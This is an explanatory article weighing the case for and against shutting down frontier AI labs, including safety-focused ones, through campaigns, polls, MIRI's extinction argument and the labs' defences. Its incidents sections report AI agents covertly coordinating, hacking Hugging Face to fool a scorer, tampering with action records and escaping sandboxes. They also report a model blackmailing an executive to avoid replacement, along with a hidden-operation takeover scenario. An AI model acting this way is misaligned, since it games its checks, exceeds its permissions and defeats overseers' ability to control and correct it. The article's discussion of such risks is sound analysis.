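# The case for and against shutting down frontier AI labs, including safety-focused ones such as Safe Superintelligence

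## What would shutting down a frontier AI lab mean, and who is calling for it?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some former lab employees have argued that these labs should stop, including those whose founders set out to make AI safe. Defenders of the safety-minded labs reply that careful developers at the frontier reduce the danger. They rely largely on the displacement argument, the claim that if one lab stops, another will build the same thing, perhaps less carefully. They also cite a "race to the top", the theory that a lab with good safety practices pushes its competitors to adopt them.

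Most demands to stop come from a fear of loss of control, an outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The fear is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No lab has a method that guarantees alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

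### The companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and it defines the term as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging the London company DeepMind with its own Brain team, and the lab says it aims to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021 and say it exists to make the arrival of powerful AI go safely. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024, and the company says a safe superintelligence is the only product it intends to build. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also pursues superintelligence but claims no comparable safety mission, and neither do the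 leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

A safety-focused lab is a current or aspiring frontier lab whose stated purpose is to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic and SSI fit that description. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to place, since both promise safety but say their purpose is broad benefit. These are the companies' own descriptions, and each company gains if customers, recruits and governments believe them.

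### What there is to stop

"Shutting down a lab" could mean closing the company, but more often it means ending frontier development. A lab does at least four things, and a demand for a shutdown could cover some and not others. It trains models, which takes vast amounts of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI). Its staff use those models internally, often before anyone outside sees them. It releases models, either as a service it can withdraw or by publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which nobody can take back. It also does safety research, testing models for dangerous behaviour and looking for ways to prevent it.

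A ban on releasing models would still let a lab use its best model internally, where recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems) would happen. A ban on training would leave existing models on sale and in use.

### Five demands, from mildest to most severe

Pacing means limiting the speed of capability progress without stopping it, for instance by requiring a wait between models. Some people in the industry support it. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had that September endorsed slowing the AI race, and AI company employees had already asked in a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, for government help with pacing.

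A conditional pause is a commitment to stop if a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing. Labs usually write such commitments into a safety framework, a published policy describing which dangers the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. How much the pause constrains a lab therefore depends on how the policy is worded and who decides whether the conditions for stopping have been met.

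In a unilateral exit, one lab ends frontier development while its rivals continue. This is a drastic change for the lab but may have little effect on the world, so its place in the ranking depends on whether one counts the lab's activity or the whole industry's. The lab might still sell its existing models and study their safety, or it might close.

In a coordinated halt, several labs or states stop on agreed terms, and each can check that the others comply. Checking is essential because a lab that suspects a rival of training in secret has a strong reason to resume. The terms also have to deal with capability overhang, which is unused potential, such as stockpiled chips, that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the halt ends.

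In a compulsory shutdown, a government orders labs to stop frontier development, with or without their consent. A single government's order does not bind developers outside its jurisdiction.

| Demand | Training stronger models | Use inside the lab | Release | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Continues, more slowly | Continues, perhaps with limits on AI-run research | Continues, perhaps after a wait | Continues |
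| Conditional pause | Continues until the trigger, then usually stops | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Continues |
| Unilateral exit | Stops at one lab | May continue with existing models | Existing models may stay on sale | May continue on existing models |
| Coordinated halt | Stops for all parties above an agreed level | Continues unless the terms cover it | Existing models usually stay on sale | Continues, often as the purpose of the halt |
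| Compulsory shutdown | Stops wherever the order applies | Depends on the order | Anything from no change to withdrawal | May continue on existing or smaller models |

People often confuse the last three, though each would require a different actor (one company, a group of companies or a government). A lab with a conditional pause keeps building until someone finds a danger, whereas many campaigners want a halt until someone shows that building is safe. When there is little evidence either way, the first rule allows development and the second forbids it.

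### The public calls, 2023 to 2025

The first call to reach a wide audience was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

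The proposed pause also applied only to training, not to AI development in general. The signatories wanted researchers to work on making existing systems safer and more transparent while labs and outside experts drew up shared safety protocols. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the text gave no method of verification. More than 1,100 people had signed at the launch, and the total later reached 31,810, but the labs did not pause.

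Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. His TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. He wanted states to close the large chip clusters and to cap the compute anyone could use for training, then lower the cap over time. Allied nuclear powers, he wrote, should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such runs. The article had no other signatories, and its proposals are at the severe end of the range. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the letter, closing the clusters would presumably also take most large commercial models out of service, since they run on the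 same kind of machine.

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter drew.

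The Statement covers less than the 2023 letter because it would forbid only superintelligence, but it could last much longer. It contains no compute threshold and names nobody to judge when scientists agree, so a lab could keep training its next model by arguing that the model would fall short of superintelligence. Signatories also interpret the Statement differently. In comments that Hardin collected, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and presented it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wanted people to develop powerful AI tools "rapidly", so long as nobody built autonomous machines smarter than humans. Signing the Statement is therefore weak evidence that someone wants today's labs to close.

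### The protests of 2026

Street protests have drawn far fewer people. PauseAI, one of the groups behind them, campaigns for an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful systems. Another group, Stop AI, uses civil disobedience and seeks a permanent ban on superintelligence. On 11 July 2026 hundreds of people marched in San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carrying banners reading "Stop the AI Race" and "Pause AI" (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). The marchers made no exception for Anthropic, the safety-focused lab among the three.

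The autumn protests in the city were smaller. About two dozen people rallied outside the Dreamforce technology conference on 17 September, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). A similar number stood outside OpenAI's office on 20 October as part of a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable, a nonprofit whose founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions, organised the walkout to demand a pause long enough for the public and Congress to set rules. Some protesters carried signs about data centres' water use, which a halt to frontier training would only partly address.

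More than 100 people protested at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day of its stock market debut. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested four of them for blocking the front doors, including Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", also attended. Anthropic's own paperwork for the share sale, quoted by Pho, warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper guardrails.

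Many in that crowd asked for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Taken literally, that would restrict what a lab does with its models in-house but allow ordinary training and sales to continue, which is much less than the chant of "Stop AI!" suggests. Protesters at the Nasdaq in New York on the same day objected to the exposure of workers' pension savings to an AI bubble and to the military's use of Claude (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*). Neither complaint is a call to halt frontier development. In politics, too, calls for regulation can be presented as calls for a halt. The congresswoman quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) was asking for regulation.

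### What the public wants

In a late-September survey of 2,140 US adults, 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it too quick, compared with 54% of Republicans. But a person can think AI is developing too quickly and want nothing stronger than better testing.

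Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, gave respondents more of a real choice by asking which of four options came closest to their view of what AI companies in the US should do. Thirty percent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found more support for slowing down than for stopping.

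The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely voters in February, found far higher support for a ban. In it, 69% agreed that developing superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on a safe and controllable way to do it, and until the public strongly backs it; 9% disagreed. Much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked. Superintelligence is more alarming and more distant than "powerful AI systems", and it is easier to agree with one statement than to pick it over three others. The Institute also campaigns for the prohibition it asked about. The 69% is still evidence that voters approve of the principle, but it is weak evidence of how many would choose a halt over the alternatives.

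People also endorse several remedies at once. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least a third must have backed both. Those answers are consistent if they wanted a pause followed by slow development, but campaigners for either policy could count the same respondents as supporters.

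Agreement is widest on measures that would not immediately stop AI development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the same share favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust is a problem for any plan that relies on a lab's own promise to pause.

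President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. But Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China a highly important goal for AI policy, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

People who support one of the five demands may not support the others. Someone who accepts the displacement argument, that rivals would fill the gap, can oppose a unilateral exit and still favour a halt that binds everyone. Someone who thinks it wrong to build a technology that might kill people may want Anthropic to close whatever its rivals do. An industry executive can ask for pacing in order to avoid a ban. Quinnipiac asked only about companies in the US, and the "stop" option did not specify whether they would stop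 by choice or by law. None of these poll results measures support for one lab closing while the others continue.

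## How strong is the claim that these labs endanger everyone?

The demand that every frontier lab close rests mostly on an argument that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a full statement of it in February 2025. In condensed form, the argument of MIRI's *The Problem* has four premises:

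1. AI capability will not stop at the human level.
2. Very capable systems will pursue goals.
3. Present methods do not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be fatal, and nobody could undo the mistake.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. The argument has four premises, so to reach 90%, each would need a probability of about 97% on average, assuming the ones before it are true. Someone who gave each premise only 60% would still arrive at 13%. Even if the argument is much weaker than MIRI thinks, it can therefore leave a risk that few people would accept from an aircraft or a drug.

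### Premise 1: capability does not stop at the human level

Some of MIRI's reasons are physical. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding processors to a computer is easier than enlarging a brain. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and played better than any person within three days. Recursive self-improvement could speed up progress further.

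Most of the detailed criticism concerns speed. In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers debate, called this false, citing chess and Go among the counterexamples. A defender of the text agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic.

The speed matters because a few years with roughly human-level systems would let people study them and use them for safety work. The same critic thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Another participant replied that such systems would be at least as useful for making AI more capable, and that labs have stronger incentives to use them that way.

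Recent evidence gives some support to the faster view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. As the head of Anthropic, he has a commercial reason to describe its products as powerful, though he was using the point to argue for slowing down.

### Premise 2: very capable systems will pursue goals

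This premise does not require an AI to have desires. The chess program Stockfish presumably has none, yet it plays to win and changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it. MIRI argues that any system able to complete long tasks in an unpredictable world must behave in much the same way. Such a system would then have reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, since either would stop it from reaching its goal, and to acquire resources, which help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

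A commenter who studies the inner workings of AI models objected that today's systems are very easy to shut down, because developers run them in closed environments and can interrupt them at any moment. Another asked why a system could not pursue its goal while accepting that people may change it. MIRI answers that customers want agents that overcome obstacles, and that labs are training agents to do this. This makes persistence likely, but a persistent system can still stop when told. The argument that it would also resist correction is largely theoretical.

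### Premise 3: present methods do not reliably set those goals

Engineers train an AI model by adjusting a huge network until its outputs score well, not by writing a goal into it, and many different internal aims could produce the same outputs. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced a taste for sweet and fatty food that now often harms them. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good aims if the model can recognise a test. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that such recognition was already "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

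The labs reply that their methods work better than this suggests. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that stronger models tend to follow users' intentions more closely, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. They hope that such models will work out how to make later ones safe. The executives have an interest in making these claims, and they concede that the rarer failures can do more damage. But Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

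As worded above, this premise is the best supported of the four. MIRI makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence is "very likely" to have the wrong goals, but an unreliable method may still succeed.

### Premise 4: a mistake could not be undone

Developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to take over. A hostile system could behave well until it was strong enough, and if it then took over, there might be nobody left to learn from the failure. MIRI calls this having to succeed on the "first critical try". A LessWrong user defending the argument compared it to raising a dragon in a city, where experience with the harmless young dragon may not apply once it can burn the city down, however slowly it grows.

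A critic replied that a difference between two situations proves little by itself, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. In the critic's view, anyone making this argument has to say which difference would make the safety methods fail. But the critic accepted that tests would be misleading if the AI was already working against its developers and waiting for a chance to act. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would notice such scheming in weaker systems first.

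Others doubt that a single AI could dominate. They expect many systems with different owners to check one another, as firms and states do now. Such checks offer less protection than they seem to. If most of the systems were copies of a few models, they might share the same aims and cooperate. Markets also protect people partly because human work is useful, and MIRI points out that horses lost that protection when cars replaced them.

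### What people inside the labs say

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

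He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that racing would force it to cut corners later. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. His account is good evidence of what staff believe and the pressure they feel, but it does not document a specific breach.

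Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one. He was talking about future systems. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he called the risk from existing models "low". Marks added that more senior employees were more concerned.

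Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that week, expressed a similar fear. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted him as expecting people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | MIRI |
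| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade | The Next Web |
| Typical machine learning researcher, 2022 survey | 5%, or 10% when asked about loss of control | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome | Nolan |

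These figures describe different outcomes over different periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. Individuals' estimates also shift. MIRI quotes Hinton giving 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure for governments, and also saying in 2024 that he really thought the risk was above 50%. Some researchers put the risk at effectively zero. Nobody can check any of these estimates against past cases. People who fear AI are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, which probably raises the estimates from safety teams.

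Some suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch, since they also advertise how powerful the product is. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported this suspicion and Coxon's denial that the warnings were a "marketing stunt". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares, but it is hard to see how Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan would help it do so. The admission also deserves more weight than his 10% figure because it describes the present state of work that he leads.

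### The incidents of 2026

Until this year, the case for premise 3 relied mainly on laboratory demonstrations and minor cheating. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

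METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with the safety organisation Redwood Research on the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

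They had already worked out how to produce the answers. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. Some noted that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, although at least one refused. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check.

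The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the incident did not affect OpenAI customers' data. But the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company's security alert came on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face ended. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant that was.

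Such incidents are not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Amodei, judging his own company, considered the Anthropic cases less severe, but he urged every frontier lab to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

The attack is good evidence for premise 3. The agents pursued a passing score by means that nobody at OpenAI wanted, and the company traced part of the cause to training. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. The attack also illustrates the persistence in premise 2, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

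It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents tampered with records of their own actions, but their target was the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, wrote that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". People also regained control. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the period that the three investigators examined and could redact non-public information. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* called these terms "extremely restrictive".

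Any conclusion about more capable systems therefore depends on extrapolation. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

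In her scenario, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and bring newer models into it, while the company hands over more and more of its work. She thought agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months. As of early December, the period covered by each forecast had not ended.

A reader of Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and secrecy and teamwork helped. That would not reassure MIRI, whose argument does not assume that AI is malicious. But the attack also depended on conditions that OpenAI could change, such as the impossible tasks and the poor monitoring, so it may be as much evidence of carelessness as of what AI will inevitably do.

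### If the sceptics are right

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames carelessness. He argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, agents that have hacking tools and few restrictions and run unsupervised for days. Millions of programmers use ordinary coding agents without alarming results, he says, and labs could stop building the dangerous kind and lose almost no revenue.

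In a second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport said that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He thinks labs that expect their models to invent the missing steps are repeating a hope futurists have held since the 1960s. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, objects on more technical grounds. He argues that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He expects machines to surpass people eventually through a different approach, and he thinks engineers can build limits into those machines' objectives. He too has a commercial interest, having founded a company to develop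 that approach.

If they are right, premise 1 fails for the systems that labs are building now, and extinction within a decade becomes very unlikely. But Newport's explanation of the July attack is incomplete, because the unauthorised messages began during training in May, before the hacking tests that led to the attack. He also offers little evidence of how long the missing innovations would take to find once AI does much of the research. Nolan reported that OpenAI was briefing journalists on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models in the same week as Newport's essays.

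There would still be other grounds for stopping the labs. People could use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists separately from loss of control. That danger doesn't require superintelligence and could come from models already on sale. Another ground is negligence, which is Newport's own reason for wanting government intervention. He compares the July tests to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway.

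Coxon's complaint about private companies deciding alone also remains valid. If a lab's leaders believe they are taking a 10% or 25% risk with other people's lives, their willingness to take it is objectionable even if the true risk is tiny. These grounds are easier to establish than the extinction argument, but they mostly support remedies milder than closure, such as strict testing rules or a public say in what companies may build. They would justify closing a lab only if it could not or would not comply.

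### From a dangerous industry to a particular lab

Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that any particular lab should close. MIRI wants a worldwide ban, and *The Problem* says that a cautious project's voluntary halt "does nothing to prevent other, incautious projects from storming ahead". Someone can also take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still choose to work at a lab, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does at Anthropic.

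Suppose the whole industry carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If one careful lab closed, that risk might fall to 19% because the race slowed, or rise to 21% because less careful rivals hired its staff and won its customers. We can't tell which would happen from the 20% figure alone. Anyone who wants the lab closed has to show that closing it would reduce the risk enough to outweigh any benefits it delayed, unless they think taking part in the industry is wrong in itself.

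## Why would people who fear AI build it themselves?

The founders of a safety-focused lab think the risk is lower because their company exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. If so, a careful company could make its own models safer and, by example, everyone else's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet": if powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does, careful developers should be among those leading the work.

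The bet combines several mechanisms, and each needs different things to be true.

### Displacement

The displacement argument compares the lab's system with the one a rival would build if the lab did not. It works only if rivals are able and willing to fill the gap at about the same time, and are less careful. The lab also needs a realistic chance of building the system that matters.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made a strong version of the argument in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He thinks too many people in AI either don't believe in the risks or accept them for a chance at enormous success. He therefore thinks almost nothing is explained by the common view that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like to slow down but keeps racing whatever the others do. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, those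 people would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, he would expect only "a slight slowing down". Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and told Wiblin he was "not exactly a neutral party".

Some of what rival labs have said since then fits Karnofsky's picture poorly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who felt unable to slow down safely on their own and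 wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone. That is much closer to a coordination problem than Karnofsky allowed. He could still be right, because wanting a general slowdown is different from slowing down when a competitor quits, and a single eager rival may be enough to keep the race going.

Whether rivals would wait can matter more than how careful a lab is. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith describes a race between two countries. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is going to rush anyway, getting there first lowers the risk by 10 points. If it would have waited, rushing raises the risk by 40 points. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does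 too. Players who assume the other side will defect can bring about the outcome they feared. A lab that keeps insisting its rivals will never stop may therefore help make the displacement argument true. But Carlsmith also accepts that some competitors doubt the risk and would rush whatever anyone else did.

The argument also has an international version. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. This objection would not apply to a halt that China joined and others could verify, but Amodei doubted that anyone could achieve one.

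Rivals are also unlikely to fully replace the work of safety-minded people who leave. Karnofsky concedes that progress would slow if they left, because fewer people would be working on capabilities. Critics add that breakthroughs have often come from a few people pursuing an unpopular idea, and rivals cannot easily replace them. A delay of a few months would be a benefit of leaving that the simplest form of the argument omits.

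### The race to the top

Amodei describes the race to the top as relying on setting an example and on "market-like forces", rather than on finishing a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. His main illustration is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This is a chief executive's recollection of his own strategy working, and it gives little evidence of how thoroughly the other companies then adopted the practice.

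The strategy requires practices that outsiders can see, that recruits or customers care about, and that are not too burdensome for rivals to adopt. Karnofsky puts the most weight on the last condition. He compares the strategy to campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded to persuade food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Companies were often quick to pledge this, because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He put compliance with the pledges at about 50%, "maybe more".

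Slowing down is expensive for a lab. In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* quoted by Glenn Lockwood, Amodei wrote that competition would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks" (the danger of AI acting on its own) and that legislation was the only solution. The race to the top might therefore lead labs to adopt filters that block questions about bioweapons, but it is much less likely to lead them to hold back a profitable model for six months.

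This limit also explains how someone can believe in both displacement and the race to the top. Displacement depends on rivals carrying on if a lab withdrew, while the race to the top depends on rivals following a lab's example. Both can be true if rivals follow that example when doing so is easy, but not when it would make them lose the AI race.

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the theory. A leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. A lab could therefore accept a little less influence in return for causing less acceleration, so the theory does not by itself justify having the most capable model.

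### Safety research that needs frontier models

Karnofsky says that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a competitive frontier company, and Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success pays for research on frontier models. That research justifies building the models only if it is important, can't be done on older models, and can't be done by outsiders studying another company's models.

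Michael Dickens, who wants a frontier company to shut down publicly as a warning to the world, rejects this defence. He argues that many kinds of safety research do not need frontier models. A lab that stopped building them could study existing models and make deals with other companies for access to their newest ones. It could also spend its whole budget on safety and on coordination between developers until the money ran out.

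He is right about much of the work. Karnofsky gave Wiblin a list of 39 useful projects, including building filters against misuse and training deceptive models to study deception. Researchers can do much of both on existing models, and Karnofsky himself thinks outside groups can have as much impact as people in a lab.

The reply is weaker for dangers that first appear at a new level of capability. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) describes how Anthropic discovered that its Mythos Preview model could break out of a sealed test environment and reach the open internet. A team studying only older models would probably have missed that, while one studying a rival's new model might have found it, but only if the rival gave it early access and let it test freely. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can get access, but OpenAI set important limits on it.

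Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the whole industry to grant such access. If he succeeds, outsiders could look for new dangers inside any lab, which would weaken one of Anthropic's own reasons for building frontier models.

Evaluators would still not control how a company trains its models or spends its compute. If the best hope is to have thousands of AI systems doing alignment research, whoever runs that research will want the strongest available models and a lot of compute. A lab with its own frontier model can decide to do this, whereas a former lab would have to persuade a competitor to sell it the capacity. Some research therefore does need frontier models, but that need justifies a programme much smaller than a company that sells those models worldwide, unless the sales are the only way to fund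 the research.

### Warnings and policy influence

A lab can also publicize what its models do. Karnofsky treats this as separate from the race to the top, because it can help even if no competitor changes its behaviour. Anthropic has designed at least one experiment partly for this purpose. In its blackmail exercise, an AI model threatened to expose a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. A member of the company's alignment team said the point was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026).

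For this to reduce risk, the lab must notice dangers before others do and publish them even when that hurts its business. People must then believe the lab, and governments must act in time. Amodei has doubts about whether governments will move fast enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello to another tree.

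People are more likely to believe a company's warning if the company gives something up. Bau admires Anthropic but had always found its reason for building powerful AI a little odd, and even "convenient." He also thought OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 for show, since the company had nothing to lose. He changed his mind about self-restraint because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale during fierce competition for customers and gave defenders access first.

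But a believable warning can turn people against the company that gives it. When Hubinger and Marks of Anthropic spoke publicly about extinction in September, Newport accused the company of building what it thought was a weapon of mass destruction and having no interest in stopping. He welcomed a call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggested that Congress might act next. That is a fairly good result for someone who wants the race slowed, but it gives a lab that needs customers to stay at the frontier a reason to say less next time.

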